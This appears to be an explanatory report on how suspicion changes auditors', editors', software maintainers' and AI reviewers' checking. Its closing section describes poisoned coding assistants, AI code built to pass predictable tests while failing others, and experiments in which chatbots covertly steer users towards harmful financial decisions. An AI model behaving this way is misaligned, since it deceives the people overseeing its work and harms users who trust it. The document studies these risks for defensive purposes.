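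Before these results came out, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings after firms challenged them. Its author acknowledges that this is speculation, because the process is confidential, and better audits may explain part of the fall. The figures cover all serious deficiencies, so even a real improvement would not show that auditors had become better at responding to fraud risk.

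### Higher fees and missed misstatements

Researchers can avoid relying on inspectors' judgements by using public records of audit fees and of later corrections to companies' accounts. Brown and her colleagues did this with 14,404 yearly observations of American listed companies from 2008 to 2014.

*Can a Google Search Help Auditors Detect Corruption?* (Herbold, 2026) describes a measure of corruption risk that does not depend on a prosecution. The measure counts Google results in which a company's stock ticker appears within 16 words of "corruption", adjusted for how often the ticker appears overall. Companies with higher scores were more likely to face federal litigation and bribery cases the following year. The score captures rumours as well as actual wrongdoing, but an auditor might notice those rumours too.

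Audit fees were about 3 per cent higher for the tenth of companies with the highest scores than for the tenth with the lowest, after allowing for other differences. Yet companies with higher scores were more likely to restate their accounts later, and their auditors were more likely to have missed a problem that led to a restatement. Brown and her co-authors concluded that auditors recognise the risk and charge for it but do not fully adapt their work.

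It is less clear what the higher fees paid for. The researchers attribute them mainly to extra effort, which they infer from the part of the fee that the usual client characteristics do not explain, but they call for more research to separate effort from compensation for risk. It is also impossible to tell from the fees whether any extra hours went into larger samples or different tests.

The restatements are weaker evidence of unsuitable tests than they may seem, because corrupt companies probably start with more misstatements. Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary companies have a material misstatement and their auditors miss 40 per cent of these, leaving 2 per cent of ordinary companies with an undetected misstatement. If 10 per cent of corrupt companies have a material misstatement and their auditors use better tests that miss only 30 per cent, 3 per cent of corrupt companies still have an undetected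 one. The auditors would have to cut the share they miss to 20 per cent to bring that rate down to 2 per cent. Corrupt companies could therefore have a higher restatement rate even if their auditors did better work. The study supports the claim that auditors do not adjust enough, but it can't show that they make no adjustment.

### Why auditors can adjust and still fall short

The study of 202 clients examined whether changes to the audit plan followed the risk, while the AFM's review examined whether auditors had collected enough evidence about a fraud risk they had already identified, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. For example, an auditor who responds to suspicious sales by checking twice as many possibly forged delivery notes has adjusted the plan but still has too little evidence.

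Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients, 40 of them with a high risk of fraud. Its auditors change their plans for 20 of the high-risk clients and 5 of the others. They have changed 25 per cent of all plans, which is between the 20 and 31 per cent found after SAS 82, and they have done so six times as often for high-risk clients as for the others. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the auditors respond to risk.

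An inspector who looks only at the 40 high-risk audits would see 20 standard plans and 20 changed ones. If the standard plans don't suit these risks, and half of the changed plans only enlarge a sample of the company's own papers, 30 of the 40 audits (75 per cent) lack good evidence. That is close to the AFM's 72 per cent, although both results come from the same audits.

The real studies also cover different periods and auditing standards. The AFM looked at Dutch audits more than 20 years after SAS 82 came into force, and a modern standard programme may already include tests that an earlier auditor would have had to add. The AFM's figures also don't separate auditors who changed nothing from those who made an inadequate change, and the two need different remedies. An auditor who changes nothing may need more time or a stronger incentive to act on the risk, while one who enlarges the wrong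 test may need help from a fraud specialist.

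## Psychology experiments on suspicion and lie detection

Psychologists who study lie detection know who is lying because they ask people to lie or tell the truth, whereas an inspector reading an audit file seldom knows whether the client was committing fraud. The psychologists show recordings of these people to a second group and count how many lies and truths that group identifies correctly. This lets them check whether people who become suspicious get better at telling lies from truths or just call more statements lies.

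### Near-chance accuracy

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of less than a minute, each from a different stranger. The judges had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

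The studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they usually also doubted more of the truths. The share of messages they believed was unrelated to the share they judged correctly.

A judge this weak is of little use when lies are rare. If 50 statements in 1,000 were lies, a judge performing at the average rates would detect about 24 of them, but would also call about 370 true statements lies. Only 6 per cent of the accusations would be right, compared with 5 per cent if the judge had picked statements at random.

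Wrong beliefs about liars may partly explain the poor results. Many people expect liars to fidget and look away, but these are weak signs of lying. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, put more weight on the weakness of the available signs in general. In their analysis, making liars and truth tellers behave more differently improves accuracy more than teaching people which signs to watch. If so, a suspicious judge would gain little by watching the same recording more closely.

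### Belief as the default

In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), Timothy Levine sets out his truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to consider deception, such as an inconsistency or a warning. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

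Experiments that ask people to spot lies prompt them to consider deception. Levine's favourite example of what happens without that prompt is that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. He puts their accuracy at near zero, far below the 54 per cent in studies that ask about lying. For a reviewer, this makes noticing a signal, the first of the four steps, more important than most lie-detection experiments can show.

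Street disputes the idea of a default, arguing that people adapt their judgements to the situation because they seldom have good clues. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares the two theories. In Street's theory, people weigh each piece of information by how useful they think it is, whether they end up believing or disbelieving, while in Levine's they need a trigger before they conclude that a statement is a lie. Both theories allow that a person may believe a liar for sensible reasons, so a reviewer who misses a deception has not necessarily been careless.

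People also have social reasons not to accuse someone of lying. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that a person who is quick to call others liars may seem untrustworthy, and that an accusation can damage or end a relationship. An auditor who needs a client's cooperation has similar reasons to hesitate.

### What suspicion changes

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews the experiments that made people suspicious. Suspicion consistently reduced the tendency to believe, but its effect on accuracy was much less consistent. Some researchers, including Stiff, Kim and Ramesh (1992), found little or no effect, while others found that suspicion improved accuracy, reduced it, or did both.

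Kim and Levine (2011) induced three levels of suspicion among 91 participants, who judged videotaped interviews in which people denied cheating. They found that suspicion made judges more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths. According to Levine, the gains and losses averaged out.

Whether such a change looks like an improvement depends on how many of the statements are lies. A model that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, which he describes in *Deception and Deception Detection*, expresses overall accuracy as

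(accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

In Bond and DePaulo's averages, people correctly judge 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. If a warning lowered accuracy on truths by ten points and raised accuracy on lies by ten, those figures would become 51 and 57 per cent.

| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy before the warning | Accuracy after the warning |
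|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 56.4% |

The warning has the same effect on the judge in every row, but a researcher who used mostly lies would report that suspicion improves lie detection, while one who used mostly truths would report the opposite. Reviewers in most fields probably work in conditions closer to the first row, where general suspicion does harm unless a missed lie is far worse than a false accusation.

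In a study of 107 unmarried couples, however, McCornack and Levine (1990) found that suspicion substantially improved people's ability to detect a partner's deception under certain conditions. Someone who knows the speaker well may have better clues than a stranger. But Levine says his understanding of this result changed once he and his colleagues realised that accuracy has to be measured separately for truths and lies.

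Stel and her co-authors reported a much worse effect. They asked 93 students to narrow or widen their eyes, supposedly as an extra task, while watching eight clips of people lying or telling the truth. In a pilot test, people who narrowed their eyes had trusted others less. In the main experiment, students with narrowed eyes rated the truth tellers as more deceitful than the liars, while students with widened eyes rated the liars as more deceitful. The researchers found a similar reversal in a second study and attributed it partly to false beliefs about how liars behave.

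Levine doubts this explanation. He argues that signs such as blinking are nearly useless but not strongly misleading, so judges who rely on them should do no worse than chance. He suggests that the speakers may have been unusual, since a study with only a few speakers can easily include too many awkward honest people or smooth liars. This is a serious possibility for the first study, which used eight clips. Neither side's evidence suggests that distrust alone makes people good at spotting lies.

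### Police investigators and students

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, tested whether training and experience help police investigators detect lies. Investigators and students judged recordings of suspects who all denied a crime, some truthfully. Training and experience did not improve the investigators' ability to separate the guilty from the innocent (discrimination, in signal detection theory), but did make them more likely to judge a suspect deceitful (response bias). The investigators were also more confident than the students.

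Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, designed an experiment that could distinguish a general suspicion of lying from a presumption of guilt in police investigators. They recorded prison inmates giving either a true confession to the crime they were imprisoned for or, as instructed, a false confession to another inmate's crime. Investigators who generally suspect lying should doubt these confessions, while those who presume guilt should believe them.

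The 57 investigators accepted 64 per cent of the true confessions, about the same as the 61 students, but they also accepted 67 per cent of the false ones, compared with 46 per cent for the students. Overall, the investigators were right 48 per cent of the time and the students 59 per cent. Investigators with more years of service were less accurate, although a correlation within such a small group is weak evidence that experience was the cause.

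A professional who is very suspicious of a person can still be too quick to trust a statement that fits the suspicion. For example, an auditor who has decided that a warehouse manager is a thief could accept a colleague's accusation against the manager without checking it.

Kassin and his co-authors then tried to correct the bias in a second experiment by telling participants that exactly half the confessions were false. The investigators stopped favouring guilt, which changed how often they judged confessions false, but they became no better at telling which ones were false and no less confident.

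Whether the judges watched the confessions or only heard them had a larger effect. In the first experiment, people who only heard the confessions were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who watched the video. Both students and investigators did better with sound alone. In Bond and DePaulo's wider review, people did about equally well with sound alone and with sound and pictures, and worse with pictures alone, so the review does not support a general rule that sound alone is better. The words seem more useful than the speaker's appearance, and the video may have distracted the judges from them.

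### Different questions and better evidence

Most of these judges watched a fixed recording, whereas a reviewer can usually ask questions. Asking more questions does not necessarily help, however. People who hear someone being questioned are more likely to believe the answers than people who hear the same answers without the questioning, but they are no more accurate. Levine calls this the probing effect. Perhaps people take answering a few questions as a sign of honesty, even when a liar could have answered them easily. An auditor who asks a manager to explain an odd figure, and records the explanation, may be reassured in the same way.

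The interviewer's choice of question affects accuracy more than suspicion alone usually does. In *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), Levine had 81 South Korean students judge interviews with Americans. Their accuracy ranged from about 30 per cent to 65 per cent, depending on the type of question the interviewer had asked. The best questions raised accuracy above the usual average of 54 per cent, but the worst left it well below what guessing would achieve, so changing the method does not guarantee improvement.

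The Strategic Use of Evidence is an interviewing technique that aims to make liars easier to distinguish. The interviewer holds back the evidence until the suspect has given an account. For example, an auditor might have a gate log showing that no lorry left the warehouse on 30 December. If the auditor shows it to the sales manager first, the manager can say that the customer collected the goods from another site. If the auditor first asks how the goods left, a manager who invented the sale may describe a lorry that the log contradicts, while an honest manager has a good chance of giving an account that fits the log.

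*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which people reached around 70 per cent accuracy using such techniques, structured ways of analysing statements, or simple rules like looking for detail. That figure is well above what unaided judges achieve, whether or not they are suspicious, but it covers a mixture of methods and so does not measure the benefit of holding back evidence.

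Background knowledge can also help. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, judges who had already seen a speaker were right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had not. This small gain comes only from knowing how the person normally behaves.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by watching the speaker. Levine reports that they discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what the speaker said. Investigators who can check facts and consider motives can do much better than the experiments suggest. Auditors take the same approach when they seek source evidence, such as the customers' payment dates in the lumber wholesaler case.

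### Accusations from an AI system

A reviewer may also get a verdict from software. Loconte and colleagues told participants that an AI system had judged whether each of ten statements was true. The statements described real or partly invented experiences, such as a car accident, that someone might lie about to get insurance money. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy, which was 54 per cent for some participants and 89 per cent for others. They analysed data from 373 people after excluding 120 for inattention.

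The AI gave each verdict on a sliding scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants then answered on the same scale. The researchers scored the answers by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would score 0.50, and perfect judgment would score 1.

| | AI alone | Participants who saw the AI's verdicts |
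|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Strong AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |

These figures are not percentages of correct answers, although the paper's discussion calls them accuracy. Participants using the weak AI did not outperform it by a statistically significant margin, and those using the strong AI did much worse than they would have by copying its answers. An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) had a similar result. Their software was right 69 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance level when people could adjust or overrule its judgements.

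Participants departed further from the AI's rating when it classified a statement as a lie than when it classified one as true. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the supposed lies about 19 points more truthful than the AI did, but the supposed truths only about 5 points less truthful. The gap also grew with the AI's confidence, especially for statements it classified as lies. Loconte and his co-authors concluded that people reject confident accusations.

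The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. For example, a participant might rate a statement 60 unaided and always move halfway towards the AI's rating. If the AI makes a hesitant accusation, with a rating of 45, the participant answers 52.5, 7.5 points away from the AI. If it makes a confident accusation, with a rating of 5, the participant answers 32.5, 27.5 points away. By the researchers' measure, the participant departed much further from the confident accusation, even though it had more influence and changed the participant's verdict from "truth" to "lie".

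The experiment had no group that judged the statements without AI, so it is unclear how much each AI verdict influenced participants. This also makes the difference between accusations and reassurances hard to interpret. Participants may have resisted accusations in particular, or they may have tended to believe most statements whatever the AI said.

Participants did give up much of the strong system's advantage by departing too often from verdicts that were right 89 per cent of the time. Part of the reason may be overconfidence, because those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its ratings. The social consequences of accusing someone are a less convincing explanation here, since participants judged anonymous statements and nobody suffered if they answered "lie". Disregarding the AI's confidence was not a mistake in this experiment, because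 the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one.

Loconte and his co-authors describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which participants who asked for an algorithm's prediction were more likely to follow it when it indicated a lie than participants who received one automatically. A reviewer who seeks a second opinion may already be suspicious, or may feel less responsible for making an accusation after an algorithm has predicted a lie.

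### Laboratory lies and professional review

The 54 per cent average does not show how often auditors or editors catch deception. Most of the judges in the underlying studies saw a stranger briefly, with no records to consult and no reward for being right. About half the statements were lies, and the judges knew the studies were about lying. Professional reviewers can spend days on a case, compare documents and contact people who have no reason to help the deceiver.

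Other differences make the professional's task harder. Deception is usually much rarer than in the laboratory, and nobody tells the professional beforehand that the task is about deception. A manager who forges invoices may have months to prepare, whereas many laboratory liars had no time. In the experiments that varied preparation, judges found planned messages harder to classify than unplanned ones.

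The distinction between accuracy and bias applies to professional work better than the percentages do. But in most of the experiments, suspicious participants could only change their verdict. Stel and her co-authors cite research suggesting that suspicious people, who are unsure of someone's motives, are more willing to look for further information than distrustful people, who already expect the worst. Auditors can look for more information, for example by writing to the customer, but participants with a fixed recording and two possible answers cannot.

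## How journal editors and software maintainers changed their checks after deception

Like auditors, journal editors and software maintainers can ask for more evidence when they become suspicious. Editors at the medical journal *Anaesthesia* and maintainers of the Linux software project both learned that contributors had deceived them, and both left a public record of their response. Public cases are a selected sample, because an editor who never looks for false data has none to report, and a deceiver who keeps quiet may never be discovered. The two cases therefore show what reviewers can do after a deception, but not how often they do it.

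### From summary results to individual patients

*Anaesthesia* publishes randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random. A paper usually describes the patients only in summary, such as the average age in each group. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ at the start by about as much as chance predicts. Groups that are far too similar or far too different are a sign of fraud.

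Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, describes using this test and others on 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He was one of its editors and had previously found false data in published trials, nearly always because the authors had lied.

At first he asked for individual patient data only when a trial looked suspicious. These data come as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Reasons for suspicion included earlier false data from the same authors or institution, text or tables copied from other papers, mismatches with the trial's registered plan, and implausible results. Over the next two years, the journal struggled to get universities and other employers to investigate the trials he doubted. From early 2019, it asked for the data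 as soon as a trial arrived from any of the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that it also asked for the data from every trial it had provisionally accepted.

A typical paper reported five measurements from the start of the trial, while a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells to make repeated values stand out, looked for sequences that recurred in a column, examined the final digits, and recalculated the published results. Making up thousands of values without leaving a pattern is harder than making up an average, which gives a reviewer little to examine.

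### How often Carlisle found false data

Carlisle found false data in 73 of the 526 trials (14 per cent). He classed 43 of these as "zombies", meaning he thought the journal would have had to retract them if the flaws had emerged after publication. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with individual patient data (44 per cent) and in 6 of the 373 without (2 per cent).

Both figures cover error as well as fraud. False data included wrong calculations, and a zombie trial could be the work of an incompetent author as well as a dishonest one. The journal published two of the trials after helping their authors correct errors that the editors considered minor and unintentional.

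Comparing 44 per cent with 2 per cent is also unfair if the editor asked for data mainly where he was already suspicious. Suppose an editor picks out 20 suspicious trials from 100, and 10 of them and 4 of the other 80 contain false data. Even if the editor could detect every false trial without a spreadsheet, he would find false data in 50 per cent of the trials for which he requested data and 5 per cent of the rest.

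Splitting Carlisle's counts at March 2019, when the policy changed, helps to separate the effect of the data from the effect of suspicion.

| Period | Individual data | Trials | False data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | Yes | 16 | 8 (50%) | 5 |
| Before March 2019 | No | 298 | 4 (1%) | 3 |
| After March 2019 | Yes | 137 | 59 (43%) | 35 |
| After March 2019 | No | 75 | 2 (3%) | 0 |

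Only the first 16 spreadsheets came from trials that Carlisle had singled out as suspicious. Once the journal asked for data routinely, the share of spreadsheets with false data fell only from 50 to 43 per cent, so suspicion about particular trials explains little of the gap.

The routine requests still depended partly on country, and the countries on the list may have differed from the rest. Comparing trials from one country before and after the change avoids this problem. Before the change, Carlisle had individual data for 8 of 47 Chinese trials and found false data in 4 of the 47. Afterwards, he had it for 48 of 49 and found false data in 23. That rise, from 9 to 47 per cent, is large to attribute to a change in the quality of submissions or to Carlisle getting better at spotting problems, though both are possible.

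Carlisle's own expectations could have inflated the figures. He knew who had written each trial and where they worked, and he trusted authors less if they had submitted a zombie trial before. He acknowledges that the classification is his opinion and asks whether his method magnified any bias against Chinese and Egyptian trials. Bramley and colleagues relied on his classifications, so their study is not an independent check on them.

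### What the summaries missed

Carlisle judged one trial both without and with its data, which allows a more direct comparison. The journal provisionally accepted the trial in September 2018 and published it in March 2019, after he had edited it through five revisions. The journal asked for the spreadsheet that same month. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on it and found several blocks of copied values when he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight. Editing the paper had not revealed the copying, and a sixth revision probably wouldn't have either.

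The statistical test on summaries would also have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, because their starting differences were not unusual enough to cross the threshold that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used to trigger an investigation. An editor who asked for spreadsheets only when a trial failed the test would not have seen the data from those 61 trials.

Summary data are sometimes enough to reveal a fabrication. One zombie trial reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 out of 100 with no nausea, and all 32 were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and the counts were independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

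Bramley and colleagues looked for other features that might identify the worst trials among 209 from the second period. There were 35 of these, and the journal had individual data for all of them. Each was run at a single hospital or centre, but so were 97 per cent of the others. The researchers also used a standard tool for judging whether a trial's design and conduct could bias its results. With it, they rated 12 of the 35 worst trials "high risk", along with 12 of the 27 with less serious problems. Someone who fabricates a trial can describe an excellent design, so a tool that relies on the description is poorly suited to catching fabrication.

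Even with the data, Carlisle missed some false trials at first. In one, he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the numbers up. Comparing a source's submissions can expose deception that checking each one alone would miss. One group of authors had submitted three trials that shared some patients, with details such as height or weight altered, and Carlisle saw the overlap only when he compared the three spreadsheets while writing his paper.

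### What journals have done since

*Anaesthesia* later widened its requests, and between June 2023 and February 2024 it asked for individual data from trials that it sent to peer review, whatever their country and whether or not anyone suspected them. Bramley (2024) reports in *Ask, and it shall be given you* that the journal received data for 59 of 68 trials. Of the nine groups that did not supply data, one cited ethical concerns, one would supply the data only after acceptance, and one withdrew its paper. After the request, researchers on six of the 68 trials found errors in their own papers before anyone had pointed out a problem. Bramley did not check whether the data were genuine, so his study can't show how common false data are when a journal asks everyone.

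Asking everyone also covers fabricators outside the listed countries, who could have avoided the routine request at submission. Bramley and colleagues accept that the focus on a few countries may have let some bad trials through. They also report that the BMJ, a general medical journal, now requires authors to put their data and statistical code in a public repository.

In July 2025, editors of pain and anaesthesia journals published a joint statement, *Editorial commitment to trust and integrity in science* (Palermo, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2025). They plan to assess the openness policies of their 15 journals and to meet regularly to discuss integrity concerns. The meetings might help with a problem that Carlisle described. When *Anaesthesia* rejected a zombie, its authors could send it to another journal, and confidentiality made it hard to warn the editors there. Of the trials in which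 he found false data, 24 were later published, most of them in other journals, and 15 of these were zombies.

Palermo and colleagues also say that publishers have software to detect copied text but nothing comparable for trial data, which staff must check by hand. Some publishers have begun to flag authors with several retractions, which helps editors decide whose work to check but doesn't improve the checks themselves.

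Researchers who follow the 2025 edition of CONSORT, a widely used reporting guideline, should state where others can obtain individual data and code. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that data from most trials are not shared. A statement about access helps an editor only if someone then obtains and examines the data.

Researchers have also re-examined trials that journals published long ago. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) describes a check of 374 trials used in 18 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials to guide medical treatment. The researchers judged 95 of the trials not trustworthy enough to include. Leaving them out changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six. A trial can fail such a check without being fraudulent.

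### Deliberately flawed patches in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Developers propose changes to it, called patches, and maintainers decide whether to accept them. An accepted patch becomes a commit in the kernel's history.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux kernel maintainers deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", to study whether reviewers would catch them. The university's team counts four, one of which turned out to be valid, while an account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* gives the number as five. None of the flawed code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

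Other academics complained about the study to the organisers of a security conference late in 2020, but the maintainers' main response came in April 2021, when members of the University of Minnesota submitted new patches that looked suspicious. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, thought they were another attempt at deception. He banned the whole university from contributing and called for the project to remove all of the university's earlier commits until they had been reviewed again. On 21 April, the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) confirmed the ban and announced that the research had been suspended.

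The project's Technical Advisory Board took a milder view a day later, when Cook (2021) wrote on its behalf in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to have been in good faith. The board soon said the same of the new patches. The maintainers had good reason for suspicion because people at the university had deceived them, but the patches that triggered the ban were not part of that deception.

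### The review of 435 commits

The board published its report on 5 May 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the report's figures for the 435 commits that developers reviewed again.

| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
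| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Four-fifths of the commits were sound. The 39 faulty ones were honest mistakes as far as anyone could tell, so the reviewers found no further deception, but they did find bugs that ordinary review had missed. The review doesn't show whether the university's work was worse than other contributors', because nobody checked 435 of their commits in the same way. A second review of any large set of commits might find a similar number of faults.

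According to a developer in the discussion below *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the Linux news site LWN, the project's reviewers considered each removal separately. They kept the original commit if it was valid, and otherwise removed it and, where appropriate, added a proper fix. Some observers thought the project should have removed everything from the university at once and checked it later. One reader in the same discussion called this prudent at any sign of foul play, while another replied that a project can't blindly remove some 400 patches. Many of the patches fixed bugs, and removing a good fix brings the bug back. On the report's figures, a blanket removal would have taken out about nine correct commits for each one that still needed fixing.

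### Restricting the source

The board set conditions for the university's return. It recommended that the computer science department find an experienced developer to improve its patches and to stop objectionable research before it went beyond an idea. It warned that the university's patches would "continue to find a chilly reception" until the university had a proper review process.

A ban on a university works only if contributors are truthful about their affiliation. The hypocrite commits came from accounts with false names, so blocking the university's email addresses would not have stopped them. The board's search for past contributions had a similar weakness. It missed a visiting student's Gmail account, which the university pointed out after the report appeared, though maintainers had accepted none of that account's four patches. A stranger with a new account, or an AI agent using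 one, could avoid such a ban just as easily.

The lasting change was a set of rules for researchers, which Cook proposed in March 2022 and which is now part of the Linux kernel documentation. *Researcher Guidelines* welcomes open research on the project and calls for good faith from everyone who takes part. The rules may deter another university from similar deception, because its staff have reputations and ethics committees to consider. They don't give maintainers a new way to test an ordinary patch, and a malicious contributor has no reason to follow them.

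### Different evidence and different costs

| | *Anaesthesia* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Individual patient data as well as summaries | A second review of the same code |
| Timing | On submission, before publication | After acceptance, sometimes years later |
| Extent | Data from 65% of trials, up from 5% | 435 commits linked to one university |
| Main cost of checking | Editors and authors | Kernel developers |
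| Main burden on honest contributors | Routine requests aimed at seven countries | A university-wide ban and suspicion of bad faith |

The maintainers had less to gain than editors from changing the kind of check they did. A trial report leaves out nearly all of the underlying data, so an editor can learn much more by asking for it. A maintainer already has the complete patch. Rereading it may reveal a fault but not whether the author intended it, since a careless patch can look identical to a malicious one. The project had to rely partly on the university's own account to establish how far the deception went. That account is not independent evidence, but the second review gave no reason to doubt it.

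In both cases, people who had done nothing wrong did most of the checking. Carlisle spent hours on some spreadsheets and thought a journal might need to employ a part-time analyst. According to the Linux report, 85 developers helped review the university's code. Even at half an hour per commit, the review would have taken nearly 220 hours that the developers could have spent on the kernel. One reader on LWN argued that the researchers should compensate them.

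The changes also burdened honest contributors in other ways. Authors in seven countries had to prepare data that authors elsewhere often did not. Carlisle found nothing false in 26 of the 48 Chinese spreadsheets from the second period. The University of Minnesota ban covered people who had no part in the study. Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university as submitted in "bad faith" on 29 April, a week after the board had said that most were not. The developer Pavel Machek objected and asked whether the project owed the university an apology. Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, agreed that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes, but left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman. A few days later, Cook thanked the university's researchers for the real bugs they had fixed.

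A routine request for data is easier on honest people than a ban, because it doesn't accuse anyone and they can satisfy it. It can also help them, as it did the six groups of authors who found their own mistakes. Complying still takes work, and some researchers may have sound legal or ethical reasons for not sharing patients' records, so an editor who treats every refusal as a sign of fraud will be unfair to some of them.

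## Experiments with people who review AI outputs

The most direct way to learn how suspicion changes the way people check an AI system's work would be to give two groups of reviewers the same mix of honest and deceptive outputs, and warn one group, chosen at random, that the system may be trying to deceive them. Researchers would then record how long each reviewer spent checking, which sources they opened and which tests they ran.

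As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly warned reviewers that an AI might be deceiving them and measured how their checking changed. Two experiments from 2026 come close. In both, researchers warned randomly chosen people that a chatbot might be manipulating them, but neither shows how the warning affected their checking. The other evidence is even less direct, because it comes from studies in which researchers warned people about mistakes, asked them to look for security flaws, or gave no warning.

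### Mistakes, tampering and deception

Reviewers can be warned to expect different things from an AI system, and the warning affects which check makes sense. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to write code that calculates customer refunds.

| Warning | What might be wrong with the code | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes mistakes | It rounds some refunds incorrectly | Run it on ordinary and unusual orders |
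| Someone may have compromised the assistant | It contains a security hole that an attacker can use | Inspect the parts that handle passwords and payments |
| The assistant may be trying to mislead | It passes the tests the programmer is likely to run but fails on other orders | Run tests that the assistant has not seen and could not easily predict |

An attacker can poison an assistant by planting bad examples in its training data. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) studied how developers work when a poisoned assistant suggests insecure code. The assistant's other suggestions may be good, so a programmer who tests a few of them could conclude that it is safe.

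Researchers don't always distinguish between these warnings. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), an interview study, uses the word "deceptive" for false answers from ChatGPT that many people would call mistakes. The difference between mistakes and deception matters here, as the difference between error and fraud does in an audit, because a misleading output may pass the check that the reviewer normally uses. This can happen without a humanlike intention to deceive, if training has rewarded outputs that look right to the person judging them.

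### Warnings that a chatbot may be manipulative

People can be easy to steer when they haven't been warned about deception. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 participants to a neutral AI agent or one of two agents with hidden objectives. The manipulative agents significantly influenced participants' financial and emotional decisions, even without sophisticated psychological tactics.

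Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings could protect people from such an agent. They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had instructions to steer each person towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions, without revealing that it had an agenda. About half the participants, chosen at random, used an interface called DISARM, which displayed a notice after the chatbot's third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled the manipulative replies, and participants could open any of them to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

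Participants rated their belief in a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for those who had it. The warned participants also thought the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical. They were less inclined to act on the advice, but this effect was smaller than the effect on their view of the chatbot's ethics.

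The researchers used DISARM to classify all 1,927 messages from participants. About 40 per cent of the messages showed no resistance. Participants argued with the substance of the advice in 28 per cent and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Only 21 messages, or 1.1 per cent, asked for sources or proof. Some messages came before the notice, but even if all 21 requests came after it, they would be less than 2 per cent of the later messages.

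The warned participants therefore seem to have discounted the advice more than they checked it. It is unclear whether the warning changed how often people asked for proof, because Smith and colleagues did not classify messages from participants without DISARM. Their count also leaves out anyone who looked something up in another window. Even asking for proof may achieve little, since the chatbot chooses which sources to cite, and participants have evidence from a source only after they open the ones cited or find others.

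DISARM also gave people far better information than most warnings could. Its chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan, which real users would not have access to. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The experiment did not include an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them wary of both.

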